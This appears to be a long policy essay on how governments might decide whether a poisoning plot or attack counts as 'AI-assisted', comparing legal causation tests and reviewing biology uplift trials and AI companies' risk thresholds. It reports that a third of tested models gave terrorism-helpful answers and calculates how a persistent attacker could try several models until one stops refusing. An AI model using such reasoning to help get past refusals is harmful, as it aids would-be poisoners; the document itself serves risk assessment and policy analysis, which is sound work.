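A defender of the standard could reply that governments should count AI use only in steps specific to the weapon, such as choosing, obtaining, making or releasing the agent, and not in travel bookings or propaganda. Hardly anyone in the general public asks a chatbot for help with a toxin, so *u* would seem to fall almost to zero and the multiplier would become very large.

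But *u* should be measured among people who already intend to poison others, not the general population, because they have to learn how from somewhere. It is the share of them who would ask a chatbot even if it told them nothing they couldn't easily find elsewhere. If half of them look things up with chatbots, many would probably ask one how to poison people.

Fear of detection would keep some attackers from using AI, and refusals would keep others from meeting the standard if it requires a usable answer. But refusals are far from universal. ICCT reports that Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with terrorism-related prompts and judged that a third of them gave answers helpful to terrorists.

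If the restriction cuts *u* from 50% to 20%, the largest multiplier rises from 2 to 5, and a 10% chance that AI mattered rises to at most 36% instead of 18%. This improvement will shrink if more plotters turn to chatbots for technical questions.

The restriction also misses cases like the one the Gavalas family alleges, in which the chatbot supplied the motive. If AI contributed only through motive or recruitment in a fifth of the cases where it mattered, weapon-specific use would appear in at most 80% of them, and the multiplier would drop from 5 to 4. Finding no weapon-specific use would no longer rule out that AI had mattered. Governments that care only about technical help could accept this loss.

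The broad version would cover the ricin plot once police confirmed the "AI searches", unless these were only search summaries that governments had agreed to exclude. Whether the narrow version covers it depends on what Saiyed asked. The vendor's report on WaterISAC's website traces his research on materials to his browser and ChatGPT history. Alexe calls the plot an early example of "AI-mediated knowledge seeking", but her article does not independently confirm the chatbot use because it relies on the same report.

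If the history is genuine, looking for a toxin's ingredients is arguably a weapon-specific step. But if the defence's castor-oil story is true, he might have asked some of the same questions for honest reasons. Under the narrow version, investigators would have to judge what he meant to do with the answers, which makes the test slower to apply and easier to dispute.

The 81% figure for US physicians is a rough stand-in for *u* for a man with an unused medical degree in Hyderabad. Confirming that he used AI in some way would then raise the chance that it mattered from 10% to at most about 12%. Confirming that he used it to find materials for the toxin would raise the chance to at most 36%, if the invented 20% is about right, so the chatbot would still probably have made no difference.

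## What if the event must be one that would not have happened without AI?

If the chatbot made no difference to the ricin plot, the plot would not count as AI-assisted under the but-for standard. Courts have long used the same test to decide whether one thing caused another, and their cases show where it gives a clear answer and where it fails.

### How the test works

An investigator would apply the test in four steps:

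1. Fix the event, such as a poisoning that killed three people on June 1.
2. Remove the AI.
3. Hold everything else constant, including the attacker's motive, money, skills and contacts.
4. Ask whether the event still happens. If it does, AI was not a but-for cause.

AI does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a case about a drug death, the U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of poisoning a man already weakened by several diseases. The poison caused his death if he would have lived without it, even though the diseases played a part. For AI, the test is how much the plotter depended on it, which can be very different from how much it told him. A single chatbot answer can be a but-for cause if he was stuck and had no other way forward. A chatbot that wrote out his entire plan would not be a but-for cause if he already had the same plan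 on paper.

The third step is difficult because the result depends on what the investigator holds constant. It is more realistic to hold constant the attacker's goals and resources than his actions. Suppose an attacker asks a chatbot a question and acts on the answer. Without that answer, a determined attacker would try a search engine or message his handler. If the investigator removes the answer but keeps the attacker's other actions the same, the attacker never learns what he needed and the attack doesn't happen. Almost any answer he relied on would then meet the requirement.

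The investigator then has to estimate how long the user would have kept trying without the chatbot. The best evidence is probably what the user did when he met other obstacles. He may well have depended on the chatbot if he had twice dropped an idea after a failed search, but probably did not if he usually checked four sources for every question.

### Which event, and which AI?

The result also depends on how the investigator describes the event and which AI he imagines removing. Suppose an attacker uses chatbot A and poisons people on June 1. Without chatbot A, he would have got the same answer from chatbot B that afternoon, but with no AI at all he would have needed textbooks and three more months.

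| What the investigator removes | Would this attack have happened on June 1? | Would he have carried out an attack of this kind that year? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A only | Yes, so A fails the test | Yes, so A fails the test |
| All AI | No, so AI passes | Yes, so AI fails |
| All AI, if he would have given up on the textbooks | No, so AI passes | No, so AI passes |

The narrow description in the middle column makes the test easy to pass, because any help that changes the date is enough. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object to using such detailed descriptions to rescue the but-for test. They point out that with enough detail, anything can become a cause, even the fact that the victim was wearing a hat. In their view, the law usually uses the time and place of an injury to identify it, and the causal question is only what caused the kind of injury that matters legally.

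That favours the right-hand column, but the date can matter, because a three-month delay might have given the police time to find the attacker. Scale can matter too. If a chatbot's advice raised the number of victims from three to thirty, a much smaller attack would have happened without it. Governments could deal with both problems by agreeing in advance on the features that define the event, such as the type of agent, a broad casualty range and a period of a year. The AI Incident Database's editors use their own judgement instead.

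Disrupted plots are harder to judge because there was no attack. In the Gujarat case, the event could be that Saiyed joined a plot to make ricin, or that the plot reached preliminary processing. If the police are right that a handler recruited him, he probably would have joined without the chatbot, but the plot might still have needed it to reach preliminary processing. An investigator who asked about the attack itself would have to guess whether the plot would have succeeded if police had not stopped the car, and whether it would have succeeded without AI.

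The choice of what to remove matters most when several models could have given the same help. ICCT's figure that a third of 27 tested models gave answers helpful to terrorists gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. If an attacker was using one of those nine models, eight others were available. Suppose he knew nothing about which models would help, and each new one he tried had a one-in-three chance of doing so. The chance that the next *k* models would all refuse is then

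(2/3)^*k*

The chance that every model refuses is about 30% for three models and 13% for five, so a persistent attacker would rarely have needed the particular model he used. This calculation treats refusals as independent, which they probably aren't. Companies are likely to guard the same topics most closely, so the chance that every model refuses a question about a poison should be higher.

If several companies' models could have given the same help, each company could truthfully say that its own model was unnecessary, even if the attack would have been impossible without AI. Since the label is about AI in general, the investigator should ask whether the event would have happened without any AI. A regulator deciding whether one company's safeguards had failed might reasonably ask whether it would have happened without that company's model.

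Asking what would have happened without any AI requires a definition of AI, as the any-use standard does. If the definition includes search ranking, the attacker would lose his search engine as well as his chatbot and have to use a library, so many more events would pass the test. Under a broad definition, he would also lose any instructions that a handler had copied from a chatbot.

### When several sources were each enough

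The ricin plot may be an *overdetermined event*, meaning one with several causes that would each have been enough without the others. Saiyed allegedly had a handler, a search engine and a chatbot. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that any one of them could have taught him everything he needed for the work he had done. If the investigator removes the chatbot, he learns it from the handler. If the investigator removes the handler's instructions, he learns it from the chatbot or the search engine. None of the three passes the but-for test, although he must have learned it from somewhere. (The handler might still pass for other reasons, since police say he also recruited and paid Saiyed.)

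Lawyers usually illustrate the problem with two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire passes the test, yet almost everyone would say both caused the damage. Wright and Puppe contrast this with a second fire that arrives after the house has burned down. That fire did not cause the damage, regardless of its size.

In the plot, if Saiyed combined the handler's messages with the chatbot's answers, the two sources were like the merging fires. If the handler had told him everything before he opened the chatbot, the chatbot was like the late fire. The times of the messages and searches on his phone could help show which happened, but nobody has published them.

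Removing all three sources together would count too many things as causes. The plot would collapse for lack of knowledge without the handler, the search engine and the chatbot, so each would count as a cause. But it would also collapse if the investigator removed a weather app along with them, so the app would count as a cause even though it had no effect. German lawyers have a version of this rule, which they call the "formula of alternatives", and Wright and Puppe reject it for this reason.

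### A necessary element of a sufficient set

Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed a better fix in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on earlier work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually existed and was sufficient for the result.

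For the ricin plot, an investigator would start with a set containing Saiyed's intention, the raw materials, somewhere to work and the chatbot's answers. They would leave out the handler's instructions and the search results, even though both existed. If the set was enough to get the plot as far as it got, but would not have been enough without the chatbot's answers, the chatbot was a cause. The investigator can then repeat the test with the handler's instructions or the search results in place of the chatbot's answers. All three were causes if each was enough when combined with the intention, materials and workplace. The weather app was not a cause, because any set that was enough with it would also be enough without it. A chatbot answer that Saiyed never read was not a cause either, since it played no part in what he did.

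This solves the problem of the two fires, but it also makes minor contributions count again. Wright and Puppe use the example of three people who vote for a proposal that needs only two votes. No single vote was necessary, but each is a cause because it completes a winning pair with one of the others.

Suppose a handler sends instructions for all ten steps of a task, and a chatbot explains only the last two. The investigator can build a set from the handler's first eight steps and the chatbot's last two. That set is sufficient, but it would not be without the chatbot's steps. The chatbot is therefore a cause, even though the handler's instructions already covered those two steps.

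Wright accepts this kind of result, but Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer who independently developed a similar test, does not. If one contribution was enough by itself, she would not count another that was too small to be enough alone. Under her test, the handler was a cause of the plotter's success, but the chatbot was not.

Wright's version goes further when the result is a decision, because information contributed to the decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour. A chatbot that told a plotter his idea was workable would be a cause of his going ahead, even if he had already made up his mind and three friends had told him the same. In practice, this is close to the any-use standard with a requirement that the person relied on the answer.

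Wright would exclude trivial contributions through a separate rule about legal responsibility, which he does not regard as part of causation. A government using his test for the label would still have to decide how small a contribution must be to be excluded. The but-for test does not require that decision, but it sometimes identifies no cause at all.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars thought the test an improvement on Hart and Honoré's account. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, claims that academics generally accept it and that courts that know about it increasingly do too, though he is not a neutral judge of his own theory. Wright and Puppe admit that the test may be too complex to apply directly in some cases. A police officer filling in an incident form would probably find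 it harder to use than the but-for test.

### What courts have required

The facts of Burrage resemble those of a plot with several sources of help. Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Banka had several other drugs in his body. Two medical experts said the heroin had contributed to his death, but neither could say whether he would have lived without it.

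Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" a drug the defendant sold. In Burrage v. United States, the trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage. The Supreme Court reversed that conviction without dissent. It read "results from" to require that the death would not have happened without the drug (but-for causation), at least when the drug would not have killed the victim by itself.

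Prosecutors had argued that it should be enough for the heroin to be part of a mixture that was a but-for cause of the death. The Court rejected this looser rule because Congress had not written "contributes to" in the law. Someone could make the same argument about AI by saying that the handler, the search engine and the chatbot together made the plot possible, so each of them counts.

However, the Court did not decide what happens when several causes are each enough alone, so Burrage does not settle the overdetermined version of the ricin plot. If the chatbot contributed but would not have been enough by itself, Burrage clearly supports using the but-for test.

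The Court also worried that a looser test would have no clear threshold. It asked whether a drug should count as a cause if it made death 50% more likely, or 15%, or 5%, and the government's lawyer could not say how important a cause had to be. Governments would face the same question if they labelled an event AI-assisted whenever AI had contributed to it, or if they used the "materially contribute" wording in California's law.

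Some of the Court's other reasons have less force here. Judges resolve unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, which was the main reason Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg gave for agreeing with the result, but nobody goes to prison because of an incident label. Governments writing a new rule can also choose any causal phrase, while the Court had to interpret the one Congress had chosen.

The practical objection to Burrage is that it lets too many people who contribute to a death escape the longer sentence. The government told the Court that at least 46% of overdose deaths in 2010 involved more than one drug. The Court replied that prosecutors had proved but-for causation in other mixed-drug cases, and that a dealer who escaped the longer sentence was still guilty of selling drugs. People who research a weapon probably use more than one source as well, so their plots would often fail a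 but-for test too. A plot that fails the test is likewise still a crime, and one government can still report it to another.

Other American courts have tried intermediate rules. According to the Supreme Court, an Arkansas court held that someone's act is not a cause if it was clearly not enough to produce the result and other causes clearly were. This rule would exclude the chatbot that explained only two of the ten steps, but not one that could have taught the plotter everything. It therefore deals with overdetermination without counting every minor contribution. The word "clearly" makes the rule hard to apply, since investigators will often be unsure whether a handler's instructions would have been enough.

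The International Court of Justice faced the same problem in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), where it used two different causal tests for Serbia's failure to prevent the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. To find that Serbia had breached its duty, the Court needed to establish only that Serbia had failed to take measures within its power that "might have contributed" to preventing the genocide, not that Serbia could have stopped it.

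The Court set a stricter test for compensation, which required a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between Serbia's failure and the harm. It therefore had to ask whether the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its obligation. It could not conclude that it would have been, so it declared that Serbia had broken its obligation but awarded no money. This stricter test applied where the consequences for Serbia were heavier. An incident label that carries no penalty could therefore have a looser test, but only if governments don't treat the label as an accusation.

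Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is another possible model. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if it committed the act itself. Under the official commentary, the help need not have been essential as long as it contributed significantly to the act.

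Article 16 covers only states that help other states, so it would not make a country responsible because a plotter used a chatbot developed there. The label also shouldn't require knowledge, as Article 16 does, because an AI system can help a plotter without its developer knowing about the plot. But governments could use the causal phrase. Saiyed's case would then count if he had learned most of what he knew from a chatbot, even if the handler could have taught him the same things, but not if the chatbot had only confirmed a single fact. Officials would still have to agree on what "significantly" means, which is the problem the Supreme Court had with contributing causes.

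### How sure the investigator must be

The standard of proof can change the result as much as the causal test does. An expert in Burrage said Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin. That was not enough to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he would have lived. It might have been enough in a civil case in the United States or Britain, where claimants usually have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not.

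Governments could use either standard for the label, or record a degree of confidence such as "probable" or "confirmed". The answer for the Gujarat plot should remain a probable no at least until someone publishes the chat history.

Wright and Puppe argue that a rate drawn from a group, however high, does not prove what happened in a particular case. Trials that compare people with and without a chatbot can show how often it helps, but an investigator still needs evidence about this plotter. Useful evidence would include failed attempts before he used the chatbot, a change in his method soon afterwards, and messages showing that the handler could not answer the same question. Puppe makes an exception for processes that she believes are partly random, such as the development of cancer.

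### Counting the steps between the AI and the harm

Summers and Coronado (2023) try to avoid asking whether the harm would have happened without AI. In *On Defining “Killer AI”*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, they suggest counting the human actions, which they call "subsequent reactions", between an AI system's output and the harm. If the number is below a threshold, they consider the AI system "directly responsible".

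The threshold of human actions needed to clear the AI rises with the severity of the possible harm. Summers and Coronado list four levels of severity: harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many. They give no threshold for any level. A group of developers, academics and legislators would decide case by case.

They present the idea as an extension of proximate cause, which they equate with the but-for test, but the Supreme Court keeps the two separate in Burrage. But-for causation is about whether the harm would have happened anyway, while proximate cause is about whether the connection is close enough to hold someone responsible. The number of steps roughly measures closeness, but it does not show whether the AI made any difference.

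In Summers and Coronado's example of a chemical weapon, two human actions follow the AI's output: making the weapon and releasing it. In the ricin plot, the same two actions would follow a chatbot's answer, a message from the handler or a page in a textbook. The count is the same whether Saiyed depended on the chatbot entirely or learned nothing from it.

The number of actions is open to dispute. Summers and Coronado treat buying materials and finding a laboratory as parts of one action because they can happen in any order. But a person must have the materials before using them, and their definition counts an action separately if it depends on an earlier one. On that reading there are three actions: obtaining what is needed, making the weapon and releasing it. If the threshold were three, counting one more action could mean that the AI is not held responsible.

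Raising the threshold with severity makes sense for an early warning, because governments should be more cautious when many people could die. It makes less sense as a test of cause, because the number of people who might die has no bearing on whether the AI helped. A hopeless plan to poison a city would fall in the highest category, so a chatbot that gave the planner a useless answer would be harder to rule out as a cause than one that was essential to a competent murder of one person.

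Counting human decisions would be more useful for events involving AI agents, which can carry out tasks without a person approving each step. If an agent chose a supplier and placed an order itself, the person would make one fewer decision. Summers and Coronado foresaw this in 2023, when they discussed early software that set its own objectives. An incident form could reasonably record how many decisions a person made after the AI became involved, but officials would still need another test to decide whether that person could have caused the event without the AI.

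### A known toxin and a designed agent

It is easier to argue that an event depended on AI when the AI designed the agent. Would-be poisoners were interested in ricin decades before chatbots existed. Without the chatbot, the Gujarat case still includes a known toxin, published information about it and a handler who allegedly sent instructions.

An attacker might instead use an agent that nobody had described until an AI design tool, such as a protein-design model, proposed it. Without the tool, the attacker may never have had that agent. The chatbot in the ricin plot, by contrast, could only have passed on or explained what others already knew.

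Summers and Coronado describe an experiment, reported in 2022, in which a researcher repurposed a drug-discovery system to look for toxic compounds. The system proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours but could not make or release any of them.

No person could have drawn up such a list in six hours, but an attacker needs only one agent, so the but-for test depends on whether he could have found one without the tool. The people who can use a design tool's output are often also those best able to find an agent another way. Chemists designed new poisons long before AI, so a trained chemist might have managed it. A beginner probably could not have, but he might also have been unable to use the design.

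Whether the event would have happened without AI also depends on how it is described. "An attack with this agent" might have been impossible without AI, while "a poisoning that killed about ten people" might still have happened, because someone skilled enough to produce a new agent could perhaps have used a known one. The event under the broader description would still meet the requirement if the new agent did something that no known one could, or if the attacker had tried the known ones and failed.

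Design tools can substitute for one another, just as chatbots can. If any one of three tools would have led the attacker to an equally suitable agent, none of them was necessary on its own, though AI as a whole may still have been necessary.

The evidence of AI's role could be better when the attacker used a design tool than when they used a chatbot, because investigators can compare a sample of the agent with a design file on the attacker's computer. A match would connect the AI's output to the weapon, while a chat log shows only what the attacker read. Without the file, an unfamiliar agent is weaker evidence, because a human expert might have designed it or it might be an unrecorded natural variant. If the attacker ran an open-weight design tool privately and then deleted the file, investigators may have no way to show that AI designed the agent.

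## What if AI must add substantially to textbooks and search?

Under the substantial-uplift standard, an event counts as AI-assisted if AI gave the attacker a much better chance of success than textbooks and a search engine would have. Investigators may be able to show this even when nobody can show that the attacker would have failed without AI. Governments would have to agree on how to measure the improvement, what to compare it with and how large it must be.

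### Difference or ratio

Suppose a chatbot raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous task from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a laboratory technician's from 40% to 60%. An assessor can express each increase as a difference or a ratio.

| Person | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| Technician | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

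Only the beginner's case qualifies if "substantial" means at least doubling the chance, and only the technician's qualifies if it means adding at least 10 percentage points.

The difference shows how many more successful attacks to expect. The chatbot adds four successes among 1,000 beginners and 200 among 1,000 technicians. The ratio is more useful for judging whether an attack that succeeded depended on the chatbot. If the chatbot never makes an attempt fail that would otherwise have succeeded, four of the five beginners who succeed with it would have failed without it, compared with one in three successful technicians.

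A ratio is therefore better for labeling individual events. But a doubling rule can't cover anyone whose chance was already above 50%, however much the AI helped, because twice that chance would be more than 100%.

### Search engines already contain AI

"Textbooks and a search engine" was a clear baseline until search engines began to answer questions with AI summaries. If an assessor includes those summaries in the baseline, a chatbot that gives the same answer adds nothing. The event would then not count as AI-assisted, even though the attacker learned what he needed from AI.

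Researchers who run trials have to decide in advance what counts as working without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, blocked AI search summaries for participants assigned to work without AI. That made the comparison clean, but those participants used a search engine that few members of the public still have.

Small mismatches in test conditions can change a published result. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Astra had taken the test with web search, while the models it was compared with had taken it without.

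Older AI models cause a similar problem, because many are free to download. An assessor could argue that last year's free model is now an ordinary resource, like a textbook, and count only what the newest model adds to it. This moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of success with the tools of 2021, and each year's best model multiplies that chance by 1.3. After five years the chance is almost 19%, or 3.7 times what it was. An assessor who compares each model only with the previous year's finds a ratio of 1.3 every time, so a rule that requires the chance to double is never met.

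### OpenAI's fixed baseline

OpenAI avoids this problem by using a baseline with a fixed date. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model needs special safeguards if it reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk. It reaches that level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so this baseline excludes chatbots like it and AI search summaries.

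That version still seems to be current, as no replacement appears to have been published. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026. The company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the document, much of which dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the High level at the end of October, when it released the biology model GPT-Rosalind-6.

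OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, uses both kinds of baseline in its three tiers of biological and chemical risk. The middle tier uses the 2021 baseline. The lowest tier covers models that offer "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", but gives no date for the comparison. A model could fit both descriptions if it helped a beginner far more than the tools of 2021 did but hardly more than a present-day search engine that uses AI.

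Using a fixed date also has a drawback, because AI gets credit for everything else that has changed since then. If scientists published a useful paper in 2024 and a chatbot repeats it, the chatbot's answer counts as uplift over 2021, even though an ordinary search would now find the paper. This overcounting will grow every year. Uplift over 2021 will also become harder to test, since nobody can give trial participants the internet of 2021.

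A better baseline for the label would be the books, papers and websites available at the time of the event, without any AI tools. This is close to what Hong and colleagues gave their control group. Investigators would then credit AI only with what it adds to these sources, and the baseline would not rise when a company releases a free model. AI now writes some web pages, so the baseline does not exclude AI entirely, but an investigator can at least apply it to a recent case.

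Governments also have to decide whether the baseline should include the attacker's private resources, such as the handler in the ricin plot. A general baseline compares him with someone of similar training who has only public sources, while a personal baseline also includes the private resources he had. The personal baseline describes his position more accurately, but no trial will ever match it because every attacker's contacts are different. "Textbooks and search" implies the general baseline, which the rest of this discussion uses unless otherwise noted.

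### What AI companies count as substantial

Anthropic has two thresholds. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. This wording includes no number or baseline. The summary also reports that Anthropic thought its Claude Mythos Preview model had probably crossed CB-1.

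The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic changed the threshold's description in version 3.3 of its policy. The old text described helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new text, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new description sounds harder to meet. Anthropic had already made other clarifications to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in April. If governments adopted a company's threshold by name, the company could change their test by revising its own policy.

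These thresholds also apply to models, and a model's rating is weak evidence of how much it helped a particular person. In *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for a 2025 product, OpenAI wrote that it was applying the High rating as a precaution, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model helps novices. For GPT-Rosalind-6, the company relied partly on a written test on which 80% indicates High capability. Infobae reports that the model scored 78%, or 85% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct in case the model could have answered.

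Both choices are sensible for a company deciding how many safeguards a product needs, but they would be a poor basis for the label. If using a highly rated model were enough, a plotter who asked it one trivial question would meet the standard, while one who relied on an unrated open-weight model would not.

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have proposed a rule with actual numbers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ask experts to grade attack plans that non-experts write with and without AI. They call the uplift "material" if the improvement on any one measure passes two tests:

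- It must be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- It must be at least 10% of the measure's range, which is 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%.

The improvement must pass both tests when people use AI to write a plan from scratch, and again when they use it to revise a plan they already have.

Because this rule uses the difference in percentage points, it can miss large proportional increases. If AI raised the judged chance of delivering a weapon from 3% to 11%, the chance would almost quadruple but rise by only 8 points. Such low figures are realistic, because the experts put the average chance of delivery at about 7% for biological plans written with AI and 11% for chemical ones.

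### What happened in laboratories

The largest laboratory trial found little benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and they were given 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the researchers provided no instructors or written procedures. Not everyone attempted all five, because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus.

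Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, though it counts against a very large effect.

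Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

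Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a factor of 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

The trial differs from a real plot in ways that matter for the label. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test whether a chatbot helps people obtain them. They also blocked email and messaging apps, so no participant could get instructions from a handler. The trial can show what a chatbot adds to public sources, but not what it would add for someone already receiving instructions over Telegram.

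The models used in the trial are also more than a year old. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND research institute to review the participants' conversations with the chatbots. They found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding people back. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but nobody appears to have published one, and people given better advice may still fail to finish the experiment.

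*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which found a larger ratio between success rates with and without AI. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine task with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

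The ratio of 3 means very little with so few people. If AI made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least that large in favour of AI about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The final count for the internet group is unclear too, because the researchers report three successes after two attempts but describe only two of those successes. They present the work as a pilot and don't claim to have measured the size of the effect.

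Both trials tested beginners, so neither shows what a chatbot adds for someone with as much training as Saiyed, who has a medical degree. Gupta and colleagues would probably have excluded him from the biological part of their study, because they accepted nobody with a life sciences degree.

### Written tests show larger gains

AI helps people much more with tasks that only require written answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

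One widely used test has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. People evidently got less out of the models than the models could produce alone, as Zhang and colleagues also found.

In an earlier trial, described in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The plans scored 63% on average with the model and 25% with the internet alone, a ratio of about 2.5. The trial influenced Anthropic's safety decisions. The company released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, partly because it could no longer rule out that such a model gave dangerous help.

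Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning study, with usable data from 527 participants. Some had an unreleased AI model, while the comparison groups had a traditional search engine. By the researchers' own rule for material uplift, the model gave it for radiological weapons but not for biological or chemical ones, although it improved some non-scientific parts of chemical plans. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers tested the model again and it no longer met the rule.

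The experts in that study also judged whether the AI's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. They said yes for 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, even though neither group showed material uplift. So a chatbot can arguably give the "expert-level assistance" named in California's and New York's laws without adding much to what people could have done without it.

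Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Hong and colleagues tested real performance, and the large gains seen in written tests mostly disappeared. An assessor should give their result much more weight when judging an attack or a plot that reached the laboratory. Written tests are more relevant if police stopped the plot while it was still being planned.

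### From a group average to one attacker

A trial gives an average for a group, but the "AI-assisted" label applies to a single event. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when a worker exposed to radiation develops cancer. They know how much the exposure raises the cancer rate, but not which workers would have become ill anyway. They therefore calculate a *probability of causation*, the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without the exposure that preceded it.

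Suppose 1,000 attackers all use AI and 70 succeed. Without AI, 50 of the same 1,000 would have succeeded. If AI did not cause anyone to fail, those 50 are among the 70, and the other 20 needed AI. The chance that a given one of the 70 needed AI is therefore 20/70, or about 29%.

In general, let *p*₁ be the success rate with AI and *p*₀ the rate without it, and let RR be the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Then

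probability of causation = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ = 1 − 1/RR

When the ratio is below 1, the formula gives a negative number, which counts as zero.

| Ratio (RR) | Where it comes from | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Bottom of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task | 0% |
| 1.32 | Their estimate for the whole core sequence | 24% |
| 1.4 | Their estimate for a typical task, rounded | 29% |
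| 2 | Doubling the chance | 50% |
| 2.62 | Top of the interval for a typical task | 62% |

A justification for the doubling rule is that if AI at least doubles the chance of success, a successful attacker more likely than not needed it. On the best estimate from the laboratory trial, such an attacker probably did not need AI, but the interval for the probability that he did runs from 0% to 62%.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

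1. The two groups in the trial were alike except for AI. Random assignment makes this reasonable for Hong and colleagues' trial.
2. The attacker resembles the people in the trial, and his task, his AI model and his other resources resemble theirs. This is doubtful for almost any real attacker.
3. AI never turns a success into a failure.

The third assumption is probably false. Chatbots gave the participants a lot of wrong advice, and some who failed after following it might otherwise have succeeded. In the imaginary group, AI could have caused all 50 people who would have succeeded alone to fail, and enabled 70 others to succeed. The success rates would be the same as before, but all 70 successes would have needed AI.

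The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl worked out in 2000 how much remains certain without that assumption. If the groups are comparable, the probability of causation lies between

max(0, 1 − 1/RR) and min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁)

The simple formula therefore gives a minimum. For the imaginary attackers, the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 100%. The range is narrower when success is common. On the cell-growing task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, it runs from 20% to 65%, before allowing for the trial's limited size. The true figure could be much higher than the minimum only if AI ruined many attempts as well as rescuing many. That seems unlikely, but no one can rule it out from success rates alone.

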